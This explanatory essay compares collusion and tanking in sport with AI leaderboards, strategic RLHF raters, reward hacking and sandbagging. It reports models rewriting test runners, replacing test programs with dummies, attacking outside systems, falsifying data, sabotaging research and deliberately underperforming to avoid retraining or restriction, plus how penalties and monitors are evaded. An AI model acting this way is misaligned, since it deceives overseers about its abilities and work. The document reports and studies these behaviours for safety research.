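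Pennock and colleagues used a computer to find rules for up to six teams that prevent collusion at $\lambda = 1$, where a team cares about its own chance of the title twice as much as its partner's. They conjectured that such a rule exists for any number of teams. But all the rules they examined from earlier papers prevent collusion only if $\lambda$ grows with the number of teams. The problem usually arises when a weak team's only win is against a team that is otherwise unbeaten. Most rules give the weak team almost no chance of the title, so it gives up almost nothing by losing that match on purpose, and its partner becomes certain of the title.

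The remedy is to give the weak team something to lose. In *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025) score each team partly on how many matches its beaten opponents won. A victory over the best team is then valuable, even to a team with no other wins. Their rule prevents two teams from colluding if $\lambda$ is at least 11, however many teams take part. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reduced this threshold to 2 by adding a bonus for any team that stops another from being unbeaten. It is still unknown whether some rule works for every league when $\lambda$ is 1.

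Schvartzman suggests that selfishness may explain why collusion is rare in top-level sport even though many popular formats are easy to exploit. Another possible reason is that the results that make collusion worthwhile seldom occur. Selfishness is a weaker explanation for teams with the same owner, who may not care which of them wins. A developer could create the same situation by giving several AI agents one shared reward. If all of them receive it when any of them succeeds, then $\lambda$ is 0, and a rule designed for selfish competitors offers no protection against collusion.

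### Chatbot leaderboards

AI developers compete in something like a round-robin on Chatbot Arena, a public website run by a company formerly called LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. As a presentation by Singh, Nan and colleagues explains, the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each model a strength $s$ such that

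$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j},$$

and chooses the strengths that best fit the votes. The Elo ratings that Csató used for football teams rest on the same idea.

The models can't easily fix matches here, because visitors decide who wins. But a developer can choose which models to enter and, in some cases, which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a small group of developers could privately test many versions of a model (27 in one developer's case) and release only the best. Developers could also retract scores they did not like.

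In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Singh and colleagues say they contacted the site in November 2024 because a model they had submitted seemed to be getting fewer comparisons than commercial ones. They then learned about the private tests. The site published a testing policy the next month, and they believe their questions were part of the reason.

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score has an advantage over one that tests a single version, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 27 points either way. By chance, the best score will be about 28 points too high on average. On the usual Elo scale, that makes the model look as if it would win 54% of its comparisons with an equally good rival.

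Entering copies gives no advantage in Randomized Death Match, where every copy gets the same results against other teams. On a leaderboard, each copy's score has a different random error, and the developer can keep the one with the highest score. If the versions really differ, part of the best one's lead will be real, and choosing it is ordinary product development. Its published score will still tend to be too high unless it comes from new votes collected after the choice.

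In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the criticism, though it thanked the researchers and said it planned to make improvements. It denied giving large developers preferential treatment. It said any developer could submit as many public and private variants as the site had capacity for, and larger ones naturally submitted more.

The company also rejected a claim that the same model could receive substantially different scores, saying that the two scores in question, 1069 and 1054, were within each other's margin of error. That is a fair reply to that claim, but it doesn't answer the objection to private testing, because a developer exploits such differences by publishing the best of many scores. Giving every developer the same permission to test doesn't solve the problem either if only large developers can afford to produce dozens of versions.

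The site's current rules make it harder to publish a score for a model that nobody else can use. Under a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, the site treats an unreleased model's score as preliminary. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score and must give the site access for at least 30 days. If the developer withdraws access sooner, the site removes the model. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. These rules make the scores more reliable, but they do not limit how many versions a developer can try before choosing one.

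### Raters who misreport what they prefer

Developers also use comparisons like these to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices, often with the Bradley-Terry model. A rater can choose dishonestly to steer the finished model toward the behavior they want.

This is closer to voting than to sport. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues point out that a team can fix only its own matches and cares only about who wins the title, while a voter has a small influence on every comparison and may have preferences about all the candidates. The theorems about colluding teams therefore do not carry over directly.

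*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing training methods, including those designed to respect a range of opinions, give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the trained model arbitrarily bad for the raters as a whole.

Suppose five raters disagree about how detailed a model's answers should be. Their ideal levels on a numerical scale are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the developer uses the average, which is 5. If the last rater claims to want 23, the average becomes 8, which is what that rater wanted. Limiting the scale would reduce the damage, but the rater would still gain by exaggerating.

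The developer could instead use the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. The median is 5 whether the last rater says 8 or 23. That rater could move it only by claiming to want less than 5, which would make the result worse for them. Even the two raters who want the most detail cannot raise the median by exaggerating together.

The drawback of a safe rule is that it cannot rely on raters' claims about how much something matters to them. Suppose style X is worth 1 to each of two raters and nothing to a third, while style Y is worth 100 to the third and nothing to the other two. Style Y has a total value of 100, against 2 for style X. But if the developer chose Y because one rater claimed to care a lot, all three would have a reason to make that claim.

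If we pick a rater at random and do what that rater wants, nobody gains by lying. But the total value then averages (1/3) × 100 + (2/3) × 2, or about 35, which is roughly a third of the best possible total. Buening and colleagues prove that a loss of this size is unavoidable: with $k$ raters, any method under which nobody ever gains by lying must, in the worst case, do $k$ times worse than the best possible policy.

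Picking one rater at random is like picking one match at random to decide the champion. Both rules are safe from manipulation because they ignore almost all the information someone could change, but ignoring that information also leads to poor results.

Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, combines them using medians and chooses a policy cautiously where the data are uncertain. It is only approximately incentive compatible, so raters may still gain a little by lying. But if the comparisons cover enough of the possible answers, the chosen policy approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

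How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A contractor paid by the hour may have little interest in how the finished model behaves, so careless ratings are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones. Users who rate answers for free may care more, especially on political questions. If a majority of raters coordinate, using the median will not help, because they can move it wherever they like.

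## Reward hacking in AI training: repair the reward, punish the exploit or permit it

Raters who misreport their preferences can teach a model the wrong behavior. Honest grading can do the same if it rewards something other than what the developer wants.

### How a model learns to cheat

Developers train language models on many tasks that a program or another AI model can grade. To study what can go wrong, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built three such tasks for a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In one, the model solves programming problems and earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 for code that passes the tests. But its code can also replace the function that runs the tests so that any answer passes.

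The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. On a hard problem most honest attempts fail, so an attempt that happens to replace the tests gets one of the best scores in its group. Similar attempts become more common, until the model cheats on most of them. This can happen without any planning by the model, as long as it occasionally finds the exploit by chance.

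In the second task, patients ask medical questions and suggest their own diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. A model that always agrees with the patient therefore averages 0.75. An honest model would have to answer about three-quarters of the questions correctly to do as well.

The third task is to write a short biography, and the reward is the sum of grades for the number of facts, the proportion that are true, and quality. Suppose each fact earns 0.05 points and the proportion of true facts earns up to 1 point. Ten facts, all true, earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Thirty facts, 18 of them true, earn 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1, so the model scores higher by making things up.

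This resembles the faulty qualification rules in European football, except that each football competition was sound on its own, while each grade here has an obvious flaw. A model could get full marks for truth by writing a single true sentence, or for detail by writing a long list of made-up details. The developer adds the grades together so that each makes up for the other's flaw, but this works only if the weights on the grades suit every kind of answer the model might give.

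### How often recent models cheat

Early models found exploits more or less by accident. The best-known example is the boat that circled in a lagoon, which OpenAI researchers described in 2016. Rogero mentions another, a simulated claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball instead of grabbing it. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are going to cheat, and several organisations now measure how often they do.

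OpenAI built one such test after its models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

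By June 2026, METR (2026) had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
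|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. Cheating makes it hard to tell how capable a model is, just as tanking makes it hard to tell which basketball teams are really weak.

Cheating can also inflate published scores. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a well-known coding test. The reviewing model judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

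Anthropic measured hacking by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on tasks that no honest attempt can pass. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the model's system card, gives these rates:

| Task | Prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problem | Neutral | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problem | Discourages hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible task using a computer's screen | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
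| Impossible task using a computer's screen | Discourages hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Impossible tasks probably overstate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because a model can pass them only by cheating. But the rate of about 80% for Opus 4.6 mentioned at the beginning came from tasks in an ordinary test of ability. METR measured it for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with four large developers.

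METR had already found in 2025 that asking models not to exploit the reward made little difference. On one task, models hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, and 70% when it said not to reward hack. It rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, though the increase may have been chance.

All these rates depend on how well researchers detect cheating. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for suspiciously high scores. When its researchers read every attempt at the same tasks, they found many more cases, because much of the cheating had failed to produce a high score. For tasks where every success gets the same score, they used another model to flag suspicious attempts. Both the score check and the model produced many false alarms.

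Rogero finds no clear trend with capability either. More capable models cheat more in some comparisons and less in others. The tests also differ too much to compare their cheating rates.

### Why no stand-in reward is completely safe

These exploits came from particular mistakes, but Skalse and colleagues proved that avoiding such mistakes entirely is almost impossible. They call a reward function and the intended objective hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

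A choice between two actions shows why this is so hard to avoid. Suppose a model can attempt a problem honestly, which passes the tests 35% of the time, or cheat, which always passes. The developer's reward is 1 for passing. The user values a real solution at 1 and a cheat at 0. If the model cheats with probability $p$, then on average

$$\text{score} = 0.35 + 0.65p, \qquad \text{value} = 0.35 - 0.35p.$$

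Any increase in $p$ raises the score and lowers the value. Plotted against $p$, both totals are straight lines, as they are for any two reward functions with two actions. The two functions rank all policies alike if the lines slope in the same direction, and the pair is hackable if they slope in opposite directions. Otherwise, at least one line is flat, so every policy gets the same total under that function.

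The theorem extends this to any number of actions and situations, as long as the model may choose among its actions at random.

With three actions, a reward can look safe and still be hackable. Suppose a model can write a clean solution worth 3 to the user, write a messy one worth 1, or write nothing. The tests give 1 to either solution and 0 to nothing. They never prefer a worse action to a better one. But compare two policies that a model might have during training:

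| Policy | Score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solution 90% of the time, nothing 10% of the time | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Always the messy solution | 1 | 1 |

Training that raises the score from 0.9 to 1 could therefore more than halve the value the user gets. This could not happen if the model had to choose one action and always take it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that restricting the policies in this way can help in general. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, there is a reward function that ranks them differently from the intended objective, still distinguishes between some of them and is not hackable. But considering only policies with high scores, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action, doesn't help. Such sets still allow small changes in every direction, so the proof still applies. Language models normally choose each word at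 random from probabilities that training can shift slightly, so the stronger result seems closer to their situation.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more modest guarantee about only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. Moving from the reference policy to the best one cannot raise the repaired score while making the real result worse. The guarantee does not cover the many other policies a model might reach during training.

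Like the theorems about sport, this one shows that a bad case exists, but not how often it will occur. Dagaev and Sonin proved that under some set of results a team benefits from losing, and Skalse and colleagues proved that some change of policy raises the score while making the outcome worse. Csató simulated tournaments to estimate how often the bad cases occur, and Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how likely training is to reach them.

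An equal NBA draft lottery removes the incentive to lose because a team already out of contention gets the same chance at the first pick whether it wins or loses. A reward that is the same for every policy is safe from hacking for the same reason, but a model can't learn anything from it.

In sport, an organiser can usually get around the theorem by giving up one requirement, for example by letting only group winners advance. An AI developer has to restrict what the model can do, much as basketball disallows baskets that players deliberately score against their own team. The AI theorem also has a stricter definition of failure. If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change by leaving a few plates dirty, its reward would count as hackable, although Skalse and colleagues think training is very unlikely to find such a policy.

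### When cheating spreads beyond the tests

Reward hacking is more worrying if a model also cheats outside its training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this happens.

The researchers first taught a model that certain exploits existed, by training it on synthetic documents that described them in one version of the experiment and by describing them in the prompt in another. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those exploits. Finally, they gave it six tests of behaviour that had little to do with passing coding tasks.

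The models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged AI safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

Ordinary training from human feedback removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, according to Rogero. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarises three other remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, including more diverse tasks in the safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may use the exploit. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable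 of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four models whose weights anyone can download. Reward hacking was easy to produce, but misalignment was inconsistent. With documents instead of hints in the prompt, the average misalignment rate across their tests was between 5.7% and 12.8% for the models that learned to hack. Much of this came from a single scenario in which an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague, which one model did 65% of the time.

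The documents may have been part of the cause. Golechha and colleagues found that two of the four models became more misaligned after reading them, before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues could avoid this with one set of documents only by making it 1% of the training text.

Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents and let two models discover a wide variety of exploits on their own. Both learned to cheat, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but they showed almost no misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. Both models did become misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour.

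Jose and Stastny did reproduce the main result. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they were more misaligned than those that had not learned to cheat.

Anthropic researchers then repeated the idea on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to get the answers, which it had never done before this training. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research.

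| Study | Models trained | Misalignment beyond the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Broad |
| Golechha and colleagues | Four downloadable models | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Clear |
| Qi and colleagues | An Opus-sized model | Severe when a high score was at stake |

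The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what decides the outcome. All of them found that models readily learn to cheat when it is rewarded, so the evidence for that is much stronger than the evidence that cheating makes a model generally malicious.

### Repairing the reward or the task

The most direct remedy is to remove the exploit. When Jose and Stastny fixed all the known loopholes in their coding tasks, training no longer produced the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues also disabled the exploits in some runs for comparison.

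Changing what a combined grade counts can be enough to repair it. If the biography reward subtracted 0.05 points for each false fact instead of adding 0.05, the answer with 30 facts would earn 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the one with ten true facts would still earn 1.5. Adding a potential-based bonus would not help, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

The developer has to find the exploit first, though. Yudelson and Ivanov built a task with many tests that the model could not overwrite, and expected it to need careful reasoning to get past them. Instead, GPT-OSS 120b learned to replace a system program, which ran the tests, with a dummy that always reported success. Rogero gives a similar example from the Qwen team. After the team blocked some actions on a code-sharing website, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

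Developers have an advantage over sports organisers, who can seldom try out a rule before a real competition. A developer can run a training task thousands of times, look for exploits and start again. But this becomes harder as training grows. Qi and colleagues say that hacking is very difficult to eliminate from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably get harder as models improve.

A developer can also make honest work more rewarding without changing the grader. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. A model that can often solve a problem honestly has less to gain from an exploit.

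### Penalising the exploits that a monitor catches

If a developer can't remove an exploit, they can subtract points whenever a monitor detects it. The monitor may be another language model that reads the answer, or it may be a probe, a small program that looks for signs of cheating in the internal activity of the model being trained.

A simple calculation shows how large the penalty must be. Let a passing answer earn 1, and let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt passes. The monitor flags a cheat with probability $d$ and wrongly flags an honest attempt with probability $f$. If the penalty is $\lambda$, cheating earns $1 - d\lambda$ on average and honesty earns $s - f\lambda$. Honesty pays better if

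$$\lambda > \frac{1-s}{d-f}.$$

With a monitor that is right 90% of the time in both cases, $d - f$ is 0.8.

| Chance of solving the problem honestly | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.81 |
| 0% | 1.25 |

A penalty that works on moderately hard problems may therefore fail on the hardest ones. *hacktrace* (2026) found a strong effect of this kind with Qwen3-8B, a language model that also earned 1 for passing. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of its passing answers were cheats. Penalty weights of 2 and 10 cut the share to between 1% and 5%. At a weight of 1 it was still 30% to 39%, and at 0.5 it was 81% with the paper's main monitor. According to the paper, when the weight is 1 or less, a cheat can score at least as well as an honest failure even if the monitor detects it.

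Wong and colleagues got less encouraging results with realistic monitors. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. When their only response to a detected cheat was a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking. They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. With one that was right 90% of the time, cheating was worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Simulated monitors did as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate. Models sometimes learned to cheat in ways the real monitors missed, but they couldn't learn to exploit random mistakes, which have no pattern.

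Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to redesign the monitors for the medical and biography tasks, and some versions reduced hacking to the level before training. Developers therefore need to know how well a monitor will work after the model has trained against it, which the monitor's accuracy beforehand doesn't reliably predict.

How the developer applies the penalty also matters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared subtracting the penalty from the reward with adding it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Penalties in the reward held hacking close to zero in all three runs. Of four kinds of penalty in the loss, three eventually failed in every run and the fourth failed in one. Three runs is a small sample, and Wong and colleagues found that penalties in the reward can fail too.

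### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting is the opposite of a penalty. The developer leaves the exploit in place and tells the model in the training prompt that using it is allowed. One of Jose and Stastny's instructions read, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The instruction is absent when people later use the model.

If a prompt forbids cheating but the reward function still favours it, training rewards the model for disobeying, and the model may learn to disobey in other situations. If the prompt allows cheating, the same behaviour counts as following instructions. This explanation is plausible, although Rogero says that researchers still poorly understand why the method works.

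In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with an inoculation prompt used the exploit almost every time when given that instruction, but almost never after the researchers removed it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models also cheated during training, but afterwards they were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues could not confirm this. They trained the same model with six prompts, and the prompts that allowed hacking produced the most misalignment on two of the tests. But misalignment was rare in most of their tests, and they agreed with a reader that it was hard to draw conclusions from the result.

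Some of the benefit may come from removing the training prompt rather than from the permission it gave. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites an argument by Riché and Warncke that a model can learn to associate bad behaviour with any fixed training prompt, so removing that prompt would reduce the behaviour whatever its content. The paper also cites a finding that sentences similar in form to the inoculation prompt can bring misalignment back, even if they mean the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) shows more generally that common remedies can hide misalignment until a certain context triggers it. A test without that context could make a model look safer than it is.

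Jose and Stastny tried giving a model permission in advance, to protect it during later training by somebody else. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this, and even defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. The model's stated approval was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave after further training.

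Despite these doubts, Anthropic has reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Rogero writes that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended combining it with other protections.

### A ban, a penalty or a better format

After the badminton matches in London, the federation enforced its rule that players must try their best by disqualifying the players, then changed the format. A prompt that forbids cheating resembles that rule, and repairing the grader resembles changing the format. Like the rule, the prompt can cover loopholes that nobody has noticed.

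But such a ban carries no penalty unless the developer adds one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking during training but did not prevent it. Yudelson and Ivanov added a severe warning halfway through training, and cheating fell briefly before rising again. The training still rewarded cheating, as if badminton's code had required best effort but let players keep every advantage they got from losing.

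Bans seem more useful after training, when disobeying them no longer earns a reward. The warning in Anthropic's test nearly halved Mythos Preview's rate of hacking on impossible coding problems. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models still cheated at simple games after researchers explicitly forbade it.

A penalty in training is closer to a disqualification and has the same weakness, because players and models can both gain from misconduct that nobody detects. A better tournament format doesn't depend on detecting misconduct. But the badminton federation's late draw still gave pairs a reason to lose in some situations, and a repaired grader may also contain another exploit.

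Inoculation prompting has no close equivalent in the London badminton case. The federation could have allowed pairs to lose on purpose, and then it would not have punished players for following the incentives it had created. But spectators would still have watched two pairs serving into the net. A developer who permits an exploit has a similar problem, because a model that cheats on every training task gets no practice at solving the tasks.

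## AI models that score low on purpose

The models in the last section cheated to raise their scores. A model may also have a reason to lower its score, much as a basketball team may have a reason to lose. When a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, researchers call it sandbagging.

### Why a low score can pay

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. If a model scores high, the developer may retrain it, remove the ability or restrict its use. Anthropic notes that a model showing such an ability could trigger major new safeguards that limit what it can do. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, more monitoring and a period of restricted use inside the company, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

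Suppose a consequence follows if a model scores above a threshold $t$, and the model would score $h$, which is higher, if it tried its best. Let $B(s)$ be how much a score of $s$ helps the model's goal, whatever that is, and let $C$ be how much the consequence harms it. Trying its best serves the goal if

$$B(h) - B(t) \;\geq\; C.$$

The condition for an NBA team to try to win has the same form. If a high score does not otherwise help the model's goal, the left-hand side is zero, as it is for a team already out of the playoffs. Any harmful consequence of scoring high then gives the model a reason to score low.

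For example, suppose a model can answer 18 of the 20 questions on a test. Each right answer is worth 1 point, and more than 10 right answers trigger the consequence.

| Right answers | No consequence | Mild consequence ($C = 5$) | Severe consequence ($C = 30$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 13 | −12 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the severe consequence, the model does best by getting exactly ten questions right. A very low score has no advantage over one just below the threshold. This is closer to Utah's protected pick, which Utah would lose only if the pick fell outside the top eight, than to the draft lottery. A model can also hit its target more precisely than a team can, because it controls how many questions it gets wrong.

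### Tests that state the consequence

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an arithmetic test with a threshold like this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI with attempts to teach apes language, describes the design. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that if it got more than half the answers right, the developer would make it unlearn what it knew instead of releasing it. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A model that nobody uses can't do mathematical research, so a low score served the goal it had been given.

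In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a newer model, Kimi K2.6. They prompted it to pursue a hidden goal and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, a note with each question said that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and in none of the 132 attempts without it.

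The researchers then trained the model on invented documents that presented the test and its consequences as real. The model now underperformed on 96% of the questions when given the note. It still never underperformed without the note, so the training had not simply made it worse at data analysis.

The model's written reasoning suggests that the rate rose because the model came to doubt the note less often. Before the training, it expressed doubt in about half of its attempts. It underperformed in only 6% of those, compared with 95% of the attempts in which it accepted the note. A stated consequence therefore had little effect unless the model believed it. After the training, the model hardly ever expressed doubt.

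### Obeying, acting a part or refusing

Many of these experiments can't show that a model would score low without being told to. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the paper that introduced the term sandbagging for AI models instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might give away dangerous information. This shows that a model can follow such an instruction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that threatened the model with shutdown for doing too well, but also told it to get as many answers wrong as possible. A low score could be a response to either the threat or the instruction.

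Haroen and colleagues' comparison is more informative because the model's goal stayed the same and only the consequence, or the model's belief in it, changed. Confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have been playing the role the prompt gave it.

Haroen and colleagues had first looked for a model that needed no such prompt. They put 13 models with downloadable weights in simple scenarios where they faced threats such as decommissioning or restrictions, which they could avoid by misbehaving. Most either refused to misbehave because it would be dishonest, or misbehaved even though they recognised the test. None reliably behaved well just because somebody might be watching. This is some evidence that the later results depended on the prompt, although these scenarios were not about test scores.

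Refusals can also look like sandbagging. A model may leave a question about weapons unanswered because it has learned not to help with them. Anthropic therefore runs its biological tests on a version of the model trained without those safeguards. If that version scores higher, refusal probably caused the low score.

### Tests that do not mention a consequence

Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from its ordinary tests of Claude Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities for sandbagging. Another model graded each transcript for signs of it, and a researcher read the twenty most suspicious. Most had a more ordinary explanation. In five, the model refused to take part only after submitting a good answer, so the refusal did not lower its score. In four, it found a way to cheat but chose an honest answer with a lower score. In another four, it followed instructions that limited what it could change,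 despite repeated automated prompts to try harder.

Anthropic classified one transcript as possible sandbagging. The model was asked to predict some data and had found the correct answers. It could have used them to submit predictions with almost no error, but it submitted a less accurate version, also based on cheating, because a perfect result would look suspicious. The task was pass or fail and both versions passed, so the model lost nothing by submitting the worse one, and $B(h)$ and $B(t)$ in the condition above were equal. But the model's stated aim was to hide cheating, and Anthropic does not regard this as a typical case of sandbagging.

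Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar check of 800 transcripts from biological and hacking tests. The grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader would have noticed every case, the true rate in such tests is probably below 0.4%.

It may be hard to tell when a model is sandbagging, or scoring low on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people can detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find those two. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below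 the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The first team had made the task hard by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine, and by giving some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to arouse suspicion. Looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity worked better than reading their answers, but the odd habits also caused false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a later finding that such methods vary from model to model and do not transfer well between kinds of deception.

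The NBA has difficulty telling a team that loses on purpose from a weak one, and OpenAI has the same difficulty with its models. It says a model's actions alone may not show whether it did badly on purpose, so it also monitors the model's written reasoning. But when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught. Transcripts that show no sign of deliberate underperformance are therefore good evidence that a model isn't doing it carelessly, but only weak evidence that it isn't hiding it carefully.

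Researchers have also looked for models that deliberately do bad work outside tests of ability. The UK AI Security Institute found no model that sabotaged AI safety research without prompting. When it gave models sabotage that was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. In Apollo's simulated research project on AI welfare, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained how wrong data would harm AI welfare. Apollo does not think Astra's low rates are much evidence of how well it is aligned, partly because it so often mentioned that it was being tested.

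### Avoiding good actions during training

A model that scores low on a test on purpose hides an ability it already has. A model might also be able to stop training from strengthening an ability, because reinforcement learning can only make an action more likely if the model tries it. The method described in the last section compares attempts at a problem in groups of 16, so if all 16 get the same score, training has nothing to strengthen.

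Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and training samples those attempts in groups of 16. Then 81% of groups contain at least one success for training to reinforce. If the model holds back and succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, just 1.6% of groups contain a success. The developer would see a flat score and might conclude that the model could not learn the task.

Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately changes its exploration, the range of actions it tries during training, to influence what training produces. Other researchers had already suggested that this might happen. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) formally defined it and tested whether it could work.

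Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to do badly on coding problems that appeared to come from a safety test. It passed about 20% of the test cases on those problems and about 65% on others. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code on both kinds of problem. The model's score on the apparent safety tests stayed flat if the earlier training had been thorough, but rose to two or three times its starting level if that training had been light.

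Prompting was much less effective than training. On another coding test, a version of the same model that was only told to underperform recovered its full ability within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a version trained to underperform stayed well below its ability for more than 500 steps. Experiments that rely on a prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would behave after further training.

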